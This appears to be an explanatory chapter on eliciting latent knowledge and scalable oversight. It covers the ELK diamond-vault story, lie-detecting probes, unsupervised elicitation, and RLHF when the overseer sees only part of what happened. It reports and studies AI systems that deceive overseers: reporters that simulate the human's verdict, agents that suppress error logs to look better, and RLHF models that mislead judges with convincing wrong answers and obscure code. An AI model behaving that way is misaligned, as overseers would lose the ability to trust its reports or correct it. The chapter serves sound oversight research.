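Checking outcomes exposes invented forecasts, but sometimes the overseer can't find out what happened. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem with a story about an AI system whose job is to protect a diamond from thieves. The system runs a vault full of sensors, locks and other machinery. The overseer can watch the room through a camera, but many of the system's plans are too complicated for her to follow.

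The system chooses plans using a *predictor*, a network that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The overseer rates samples of predicted footage, a second network learns to imitate her ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage the second network rates highly. The search may find a plan that keeps the diamond safe. It may also find one that swaps the diamond for a fake or shows the camera a false picture, because the footage would look just as good.

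To predict the footage under such a plan, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so in that sense it already has the information the overseer needs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training the system to report that information. The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, the *reporter*, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The overseer trains the reporter on simple cases where she is sure of the answer, and hopes it will also answer honestly in other cases.

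### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted footage. Both report that the diamond is gone if the theft is visible in the footage. If the thief leaves a perfect fake behind, the direct translator still reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

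If the overseer labels only cases that she gets right, the two reporters give identical answers in training, so more data of the same kind can't separate them. If she makes any mistakes, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it reproduces them. The system would then go back to searching for plans that look good to her.

### When her own reading is the answer key

When the overseer scores a model against her own judgement, how much she can learn from it depends on what the model can see of that judgement. In the bug example with quadratic scoring, a model that assigns probability 0.9 to a bug does best, as before, to report 0.66 if its errors and hers are independent given the state, and 0.75 if her reading is a noisy copy of its own.

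In the independent case, an overseer who knows her own accuracy can calculate the model's belief from its report. A belief $p$ produces a report of $r=0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$, so $p=(r-0.3)/0.4$, and a report of 0.66 corresponds to a belief of 0.9.

If her reading is a noisy copy of the model's and the model can't see the noise, the same formula would turn the report of 0.75 into a belief of 1.125. A probability can't exceed 1, so she can tell that the errors aren't independent. But she can get back to 0.9 only if she knows how her reading depends on the model's.

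Finally, suppose the model also sees her reading. Its belief in a bug is still 0.9, because her reading is a noisy copy of its own and adds no information. But it now reports 1 if her reading is 1 and 0 if her reading is 0, so she learns nothing from its report.

| What the model sees | Best report | Expected penalty for it | Expected penalty for reporting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reading; errors independent | 0.66 | 0.224 | 0.282 |
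| Its own reading; hers is a noisy copy | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.210 |
| Both readings; hers is a noisy copy | 0 or 1, matching hers | 0 | 0.210 |

The parties' accuracies and the model's belief are the same in every row. The vault is like the bottom row. The predictor produces the footage that the overseer will judge, so a capable enough reporter can work out her verdict. The human simulator is the reporter that does this.

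### When she can solve for the model's belief

The calculation for independent errors extends to any number of states. Write the overseer's error rates as a table $Q$, with a row for each state and a column for each reading she might get. If the model holds a belief $b$, a list of probabilities for the states, its best report is a list of probabilities for her readings:

$$r=bQ$$

She can recover every possible belief from this exactly when she knows $Q$ and its rows are *linearly independent*, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. If two different beliefs $b$ and $b'$ led to the same report, then $(b-b')Q=0$, so the rows would sum to zero under weights that are not all zero, which linear independence rules out. Conversely, if the rows do sum to zero under such weights, the weights themselves add up to zero, because every row adds up to 1. Adding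 a small multiple of the weights to a belief that gives every state some probability therefore produces a different belief with the same report.

In the example the rows are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), which are independent. If the overseer were right half the time, the rows would be equal and the model would report 0.5 whatever it believed. Just above that point the method works in principle, but it greatly magnifies errors in the model's report. Dividing by 0.4, as in the example, multiplies an error by 2.5. If the overseer is right 51% of the time, the divisor is 0.02 and the error is multiplied by 50.

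The condition fails in the vault for the states that matter. Suppose the diamond is either safe, stolen in plain view, or stolen and replaced by a perfect fake, and the overseer's reading is either "looks safe" or "looks stolen". The rows for these three states are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A model that gives the states probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70% reports a 90% chance that the room will look safe. So does a model that gives them 90%, 10% and 0%. Even with independent errors, the overseer couldn't tell a model that assigns a high probability to a hidden theft from one that assigns it none.

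Another sensor could help if hidden thefts affected its readings, because the rows would then differ. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but don't want to rely on them, because a more capable system might find plans that fool all of them, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

### What it means for a model to know something

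All this assumes that the model knows about the theft. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they count it as a clear case of knowledge if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and correctly predicts the observable effects of the event it denies.

Defining a system's knowledge of a subject by how high its internal state ranks in the Blackwell order, as a signal about that subject, gives no credit for learning from data rather than just storing it. The order ranks a raw medical scan above the diagnosis drawn from it. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants to know whether it has developed an understanding of human psychology. The definition would apply even if nobody trusted the robot's answers, but a robot that only stored its recordings of the household would count as knowing at least as much psychology as one that had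 learned from them.

A broader objection is that the order can't pick out the information that matters. Information counts as useful under the order if it helps with any goal, and someone can always invent a goal that a given piece of information helps with. Restricting the goals or the computation might fix this, but one could apply the same restrictions to older measures such as mutual information.

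Rankings also depend on how finely one divides the states. Suppose a camera never shows a theft when the diamond is safe, and shows all thefts except the 10% that are hidden. A weight sensor never fires when the diamond is safe, and fires in 80% of thefts, hidden or not. If the only states are "safe" and "stolen", the sensor is a garbling of the camera, because randomly ignoring one in nine of the camera's detections gives the sensor's error rates. If hidden theft is a separate state, neither ranks above the other, because the sensor catches most of the hidden thefts that the camera misses but also misses some thefts that the camera shows.

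The two rankings are consistent because the coarser one covers only decisions for which all thefts are equally bad. It also depends on how common hidden thefts are. If half of all thefts were hidden, the camera would catch only 50%, and the sensor would rank above it. A system that searches for plans with good footage could make hidden thefts that common.

### Remedies on paper

Christiano and colleagues tested remedies by playing a game against themselves. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it would still produce a bad reporter. One plausible world is enough to rule out a method, even if that world is unlikely. They set this standard because a method that works on today's systems might fail on more capable ones with little warning.

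The builder might start by collecting better labels. One person could operate the vault and try to fool a second person who is watching, and the operator would then label the result. The operator knows which of a hundred software flaws they used, and the observer may never have thought of it, so a reporter that imitates the observer would be penalized in training. But a reporter could check for all hundred flaws, using every concept that people have, and score as well in training as the translator. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

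Another approach is *regularization*, which adds a penalty during training to favour one kind of solution. The builder could penalize complexity, because the simulator needs an entire model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. The breaker replies that the dictionary may grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, identifying the people in a room requires a long definition, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

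A penalty on computation time has a better chance of favoring the translator, which can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to reason through what a human would conclude. But with a big enough predictor, looking up the answer could take longer than simulating a human. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a clever choice of training questions could make the translator faster.

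The builder could also reward reporters that answer from early stages of the predictor's computation. A theft precedes the footage it affects, so the translator should be able to answer sooner. The breaker imagines a robber who tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal. Once the robber controls the camera, the overseer is certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still steal it. A reporter rewarded for answering early could stop there and answer "safe".

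*Consistency checks* compare a reporter's answers across different cases. Suppose two nearly identical plans both involve tampering, but a human could see it in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious. But a bad reporter could learn to give answers that pass whatever checks people can apply. Whether that takes more work than honesty is an open question, and Christiano and colleagues thought that some check might still give honesty a large enough advantage.

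The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes an entry in the contest that followed, which uses pairs of worlds that look the same on camera, although the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. This rules out a reporter that uses only the footage, but a reporter could still earn the reward by responding to the wrong hidden difference, such as whether a door was open.

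Each of these remedies failed on at least one counterexample. In 2021, Christiano still thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the problem has a solution that works even in the worst case.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

If the reporter can't be trusted, the overseer could try to read the predictor's internal activations directly. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers fit to these activations to detect some property, such as whether a statement is true. But fitting a probe normally requires labels, and the overseer has reliable labels only for cases she understands.

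*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how badly this can go wrong. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. The true bit and the answer the game calls for therefore always match in conversations with allies and always differ in conversations with rivals, so a probe fitted only to the ally conversations could be tracking either.

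Jayabahu trained Google's open model Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to every rival in the evaluation. Probes were scored by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe scores a random case with bit 1 above a random case with bit 0. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. At the network's final layer, probes fitted to ally conversations averaged 0.006 on rival conversations, while probes fitted to both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit could be read from the activations, but fitting to ally data alone led the probes to rank the rival cases almost entirely backwards.

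The overseer would not have discovered the problem by testing the probe on more cases of the kind she can check. In another experiment, Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals and fitted two probes under different prompts. Both were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Fitting the probe to both kinds of conversation solved the problem here, though it used about twice as many examples. It also requires labelled lies, and the overseer of the vault has no labelled examples of thefts she can't detect. The prompt stated the bit outright, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of it. When a model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe fitted to both kinds of conversation still reached 1.000 in later layers. But this model lied to rivals only some of the time,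 and three attempts to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit failed.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported more encouraging results. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". When asked to add two numbers in a prompt containing "Bob", for example, the model was trained to give the true sum with its first digit raised by one. The researchers fitted probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The best method recovered 75% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 89% when the questions did not also get harder.

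The choice of layer may explain much of the difference. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where a probe came close to its best performance on questions with known answers, usually a middle layer. In later layers, probes generalized less predictably from Alice to Bob. Similarly, Jayabahu found that probes fitted to allies read the true bit correctly in middle layers and reversed it only in later ones. An overseer can use Mallen and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer without any labelled lies, but it isn't guaranteed to work on a new model.

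Lies that agree with the listener are especially relevant here, because a human simulator tells the overseer what she would believe anyway. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes of Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of truthfulness they were trained on. But neither these probes nor earlier ones could detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Training a probe on every kind of lie at once worked, but this approach again requires examples of each kind.

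von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked at what probes might be tracking instead of truth. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, some of them given while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the characters' falsehoods. The researchers then built tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually goes along with it. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe has to prefer "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, to "[11]". The other tests set truth against the likelihood of the answer and against the beliefs of the character that the model is playing. Every existing probe failed at least one test. A new probe, trained partly on true answers that break instructions, passed all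 three, though these tests cover only the confusions that the researchers thought of.

### Doing without labels

Since the overseer's labels are what let the human simulator in, some researchers try to find the truth without any. *Contrast-consistent search*, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes two copies of each question, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". It looks for a probe that gives the two copies confident and opposite verdicts. If the probe gives them probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ of being true, the search minimizes the average of

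$$(p_++p_--1)^2+\min(p_+,p_-)^2.$$

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering ½ to everything.

A probe for truth brings both terms to zero, but so does a probe for any other yes-or-no property of the questions. It can assign 1 to the "yes" copy and 0 to the "no" copy when the property holds, and do the reverse when it doesn't. "The overseer would answer yes" is such a property, so the human simulator passes the test just as the direct translator does. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments with Alice and Bob, the method recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the questions, including Bob's.

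More recent methods look for agreement across a whole set of labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced *internal coherence maximization*, in which a language model labels a set of statements true or false. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others, and it loses points for contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. The search starts with a few random labels (typically eight), then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

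On a test of common misconceptions and a test of mathematical solutions, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones. The method also identified which of two blog posts a man had written with about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. But it did no better than chance when the researchers secretly defined good poems as those that mention the sun, because it can only bring out concepts that are already salient to the model for the task.

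*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why such methods can work. A more coherent set of answers has a shorter description in terms of what the pretrained model already expects, so seeking coherence is a form of regularization in which the pretrained model defines simplicity. The breaker's reply to the complexity penalty therefore applies here too. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so "what people would say" may well have a shorter description in its terms than "what is true".

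Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that this kind of confusion is common. They tested methods that use no labels, or labels only for easier questions, including contrast-consistent search and a relative of coherence maximization that needs less computation. When they presented two solutions to a mathematics problem and added a character who agreed with one at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth.

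The methods also tended to be as confident about political opinions as about mathematics, so an overseer couldn't use their confidence to tell which answers to trust. Combining several methods only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods where they can't check the answers.

### Getting a model to admit what it knows

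Other experiments start with models that conceal facts the researchers can check. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques for uncovering the information involved writing the opening words of a passage and letting the model continue.

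A secret deliberately trained into a model may be unusually easy to extract. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts. Across ten answers per question, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts, which rose to 73% after it was trained on honest answers about unrelated topics. The censored models were also good at judging whether their own answers were false, especially when told that another model had written them.

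No technique removed every false answer. Training on ordinary chat data also helped, so some techniques may have worked by disrupting the censorship without making the model more honest. These models had also learned the facts from human writing, so the answers were already in words, whereas the predictor in the vault may represent a theft in terms no person has used.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, which makes use of the human simulator. During training, the researchers describe the evaluator to the model, including how easily that evaluator is swayed. They then ask the model to answer for a better evaluator. They tried this with a model that checks users' answers to simple sums. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator. Without accurate descriptions,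 the trained models accepted about 48% of wrong answers. With accurate descriptions, and a final request to answer for an evaluator who can't be swayed, they accepted 21.6% on average. Results varied widely between training runs, and the method worked in six of the nine but failed in the other three.

The strictest evaluator never appeared in training, but training did include evaluators who rewarded rejecting wrong answers more than accepting them. The overseer of the vault has no such examples for a perfect fake. She would have to describe an evaluator who can see through it, and hope that the model's answer reflects its own information rather than its prediction of what she imagines.

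## The hidden error message: feedback from someone who sees only part

The overseer of the vault had to rate footage that might be false. Developers of language models also rely on an overseer's ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), an overseer compares pairs of a system's outputs and picks the better one. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict her choices, and then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They have used RLHF or a variant of it for ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF teaches a system when the overseer sees only part of what the system did.

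### A failed installation that leaves no trace

Suppose an AI agent has to install the driver for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the card. The overseer reads only the log. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, install CUDA normally, or install it with a short added instruction that discards error messages. A normal installation leaves a record of success or failure in the log. With the added instruction, a success still appears there but a failure does not.

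In the example, the driver is worth 1 and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt carries a penalty of 5, and hiding the failure adds a further penalty, set to 1 here. The installation works half the time.

If the log shows the driver but has no entry for CUDA, either the agent stopped, which is worth 1, or it hid a failure, which is worth 1 − 6 = −5. An overseer who finds these equally likely values this run at −2. A failure she can see is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore makes the run look 2 points better to her, although it is actually 1 point worse.

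| After installing the driver | True average return | How it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on her comparisons would teach the agent to hide errors, but more suspicion on her part would prevent this. If she assigns probability $h$ to a hidden failure, she values the silent log at $1-6h$, which drops below −4 once $h$ exceeds 5/6. For a general concealment penalty $r$, the threshold is $5/(5+r)$, so she needs less suspicion if she minds concealment more.

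### Why training rewards appearances

Write $G(s)$ for the *return* of a run $s$, meaning its total value to the overseer. She sees only an observation $o$, such as a log, and forms a belief $B(s\mid o)$ about which run produced it. The matrix $B$ has a row for each observation and a column for each run, so $(BG)(o)$ is the return she expects after seeing $o$. Lang and colleagues assume that she prefers $o$ to $o'$ with probability

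$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[(BG)(o)-(BG)(o')]\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how consistently she picks the option she thinks is better. With $\beta=1$, she prefers the silent log to the visible failure 88% of the time. If she could see both runs in full, she would prefer the visible failure 73% of the time. This model overstates how well people judge, since real people are less consistent and don't calculate expected values.

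Standard RLHF treats her choices as though she had seen the runs. It therefore gives each run the value she gives its log, so the hidden failure gets −2 instead of −5. More comparisons only make the estimate of −2 more precise. An agent trained to maximize this value learns the *policy* (the rule for choosing actions) whose runs look best to her on average. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant that skips the separate reward model, has the same flaw.

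### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues separate two kinds of error to describe how such a policy goes wrong. The *overestimation error* of a run is the amount by which her estimate exceeds the run's true return, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which her estimate falls short of it. Each is zero when the error goes the other way. Averaging each error over the runs that a policy $\pi$ produces gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$, respectively.

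A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it has a higher overestimation error and looks better. Hiding errors in the CUDA example fits this definition because it raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1. If the overseer is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, stopping looks to them to be worth −4.4, while attempting the installation openly looks to be worth −2.5, its true return. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues compare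 this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work instead of discussing what to do next.

In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then, if it chooses, a package called NumPy. Success with NumPy adds 5 and failure subtracts 1, and the two are equally likely. The normal installation logs only errors, so a log that doesn't mention NumPy can mean either that it installed successfully or that the agent never tried. A verbose option also reports success, but the extra output subtracts 1 because the overseer would rather not read it. The best choice is the normal installation, which adds 2 on average. If the overseer assumes only a 10% chance that a log without NumPy means success, the agent learns to use the verbose option, which adds 1.5 on average. If she assumes a 90% chance, it learns to skip NumPy and gets credit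 for an installation it never tried.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two faults must appear whenever three conditions hold:

1. Each state of the environment always produces the same observation.
2. The policy learned from unlimited feedback is not truly optimal.
3. The truly optimal policy is not among those that look best.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average return it appears to have. The gap between them is the overestimation minus the underestimation:

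$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi).$$

The learned policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. A larger gap requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

The theorem doesn't establish how much value the agent loses, and overestimation alone doesn't prove that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues also construct cases where the learned policy is optimal but overrated, and others where it is underrated but suboptimal.

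### An overseer who knows the policy

In the CUDA example, the overseer assigns the same probability to a hidden failure whatever the agent has learned to do. If she knew that the agent always hides errors, she would know that a silent log means a failure and value that log at −5. She would then correctly estimate the return from hiding errors at 3 and rate logging them higher. If she knew that the agent always stops after the driver, she would correctly value the same silent log at 1.

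An ideal reasoner who knew the policy and how the environment responds to it would always judge the policy correctly on average, because her beliefs after seeing evidence would average out to her belief beforehand. This is the same identity that underlies the averaging test for forecasts. She wouldn't need the log, because she could calculate the policy's expected return directly.

Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. The overseer would have to know what the agent does in every situation, which nobody can determine from a large neural network, and she would have to revise her beliefs each time training changed the agent. Someone who knew that much could choose the best policy without giving feedback.

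### What feedback reveals to someone who knows her beliefs

A less demanding hope is that the developers know how the overseer interprets each log. They could then try to work backwards from her choices to what she values. With unlimited data, her choices reveal every difference between the entries of $BG$. Lang and colleagues show that another return function $\tilde G$ would produce exactly the same choices if and only if

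$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad\text{with } BG'=0.$$

The constant $c$ never changes which policy is best. The functions $G'$ form a linear subspace, which Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*. Each $G'$ must be a sum of rewards for the individual states in a run. If the only such function is zero, feedback determines the returns up to the constant. This resembles the rank condition for recovering a model's belief from its report, but applies to the overseer's beliefs.

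In one small case the ambiguity vanishes. Action $a$ has a return of −1 and action $b$ a return of 2. The overseer gets a noisy reading that points to one of them, and she is two-thirds confident that it is right:

$$BG=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3\\1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

With $\beta=1$, she prefers the second reading 73% of the time, which implies a difference of 1 between the readings. Her confidence shrinks any difference between the actions to a third of its size, so the developers multiply by 3 to recover the true difference.

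In another case it doesn't vanish. Actions $a$ and $b$ look identical to the overseer and both have a return of 0, while action $c$ is recognizable and has a return of 1. If she thinks $a$ and $b$ are equally likely when she sees one of them, her feedback shows only that their returns average 0. Returns of 10 for $a$ and −10 for $b$ would fit that feedback just as well, and developers who settled on those would train the agent to choose $a$. Standard RLHF would give $a$ and $b$ a value of 0 and correctly choose $c$, so taking her beliefs into account can make the agent's choice worse.

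Two runs that look the same don't always cause ambiguity. In the NumPy example, a log that reports only Python could mean that the agent stopped or that it installed NumPy quietly. But a failed attempt at NumPy shows up in the log whether or not Python is there, so the overseer can compare those two logs to learn what Python is worth by itself. An overseer who thinks there is a 90% chance that NumPy was installed quietly values the log that reports only Python 4.5 points above Python alone. Dividing by 0.9 gives 5, the true value of NumPy.

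Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so the overseer's feedback determines only a weighted average of the two returns. A return function that greatly overvalues success with errors hidden could still fit her choices perfectly.

### Small mistakes about her beliefs

Nobody will know the overseer's beliefs exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity vanishes, a small enough mistake in $B$ causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred returns, and therefore a small loss from acting on them.

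The guarantee is reassuring in principle, but its bound is very loose. Suppose that in the two-action case the developers think the overseer is 67.7% confident when she is 66.7% confident. They infer a difference of 2.83 between the actions instead of 3. The inferred returns are off by about 5% overall, while the theorem's bound allows an error of nearly 2,000%. The actual error also grows as her readings become less informative. If she is 51% confident and the developers assume 52%, they infer half the true difference.

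Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of training on their two examples, using a simulated overseer's exact choice probabilities. In one, they assumed that she saw everything, and in the other, they used her true beliefs. The penalties for hiding errors and for verbose output were both 1.

| Task and chance of success | Her belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF learns to | RLHF with her true beliefs learns to |
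|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | hide errors | hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | install and log errors | stop (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | stop | install quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | install with verbose output | install quietly (best) |

Each result was the same in all ten training runs. Using the true beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF never did. The failure in the first row comes from the remaining ambiguity. The second row has ambiguity too, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. The larger gap between actions may have helped, since the best action leads the next best by 3.5 points in the second row and by only 0.5 in the first.

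These examples have only a handful of states. In a realistic task, $B$ would need a column for every possible run, and nobody forms beliefs over all of them. Developers could instead fully inspect some runs, or let the overseer question the model about what happened. But questioning the model brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### Modelling beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make the approach more practical. They describe an early RLHF experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the ball and the camera, and people watching the video rewarded it because they thought it had grasped the ball. If the developers had known what these people believed, they could have treated the reward as approval of grasping rather than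 hovering.

Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security vulnerability. A run's return is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the overseer cares about it. She rates the run using the same weights, but applies them to the features she believes are present.

Suppose she rates a piece of code at 2 because it seems valid and she misses a vulnerability. If she misses every vulnerability, the developers can't learn from her feedback how much she minds them, and a return function that *rewards* vulnerabilities would fit equally well. But if she notices a vulnerability in another program that is otherwise the same, and rates that one at −3, her weight on a vulnerability must be −5. The developers can then lower the first program's value to −3 as well, provided they know that it contains a vulnerability and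 that she missed it.

The developers are also unlikely to know the exact features she uses. Lang and Forré show that the developers can use a different belief model if it *covers* the true one, meaning that for every set of weights in the true model, the substitute has weights that produce the same returns and the same ratings. If the substitute also leaves no ambiguity, any of its weights that reproduce her ratings give the correct returns.

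A belief model covers the overseer's true one if a single linear translation turns its features into hers, both for what really happened and for what she believes happened. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. They draw on research with sparse autoencoders, which translate these representations linearly into features that people can understand. The proposal is preliminary, and they leave testing it to later work.

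The representation must include every feature the overseer cares about, along with her mistakes about them. But a covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the true one. If nothing else restricts the weights, a representation with thousands of independent features may require ratings of situations in which her beliefs vary in thousands of independent ways.

Extra assumptions can reduce this burden. In one example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and earns a reward for pressing a button. The overseer watches from below and can't tell the upper squares from the lower ones. Some ambiguity remains if developers allow the reward for pressing to differ with each arrangement of hand and button, but it disappears if they assume that rotated and mirrored arrangements are equally valuable.

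### Approval without correctness

The most direct evidence from human subjects comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, September 2024), in which people judged a language model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's answer and its argument. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

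The training used automated rewards instead of human ratings. For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models, one fitted to earlier human judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences about chatbot responses. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly rely on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
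|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, fitted to the task | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. In the first, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they hadn't put in less effort. As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models to be correct rather than to score well with the reward model. These models became more accurate, and people missed their mistakes much less often.

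After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed 27% of the official tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%, and its error was easier to spot. This looks much like deceptive inflation, although the participants lacked time rather than data.

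The study also asked students how confident they were, but the way it paid them makes their answers hard to interpret. Students earned \$9 for correctly judging a program if they claimed to be certain, and \$4 if they claimed 75% confidence. A wrong judgement earned \$1 or \$2. To earn the most, students should always have claimed certainty. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a proper scoring rule.

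A later critique casts doubt on how much the study shows about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR listed in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and reran part of its training. They found that the code had cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and that the reward models never saw the passages. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to check its answers, so the training could teach only persuasiveness. When they repeated the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

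They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up, it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only this setting and didn't repeat the human part of the study. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

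The human judgements still show that people accepted more wrong answers after this training. But the reading task doesn't test what happens when the model knows more than its overseer, because the participants had the whole passage, while the model had usually trained on too little of it to know the answer. The programming task comes closer to testing this, because a program's author can know about a flaw that a reader misses in ten minutes. But the training also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in that task, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment with these faults corrected.

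## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Studies of human judges are slow, and researchers can't easily vary how much the judges know. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) therefore used a small language model as the overseer. They wanted to know how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, but they had no such system to experiment on, so they asked whether a weak model can supervise a strong one.

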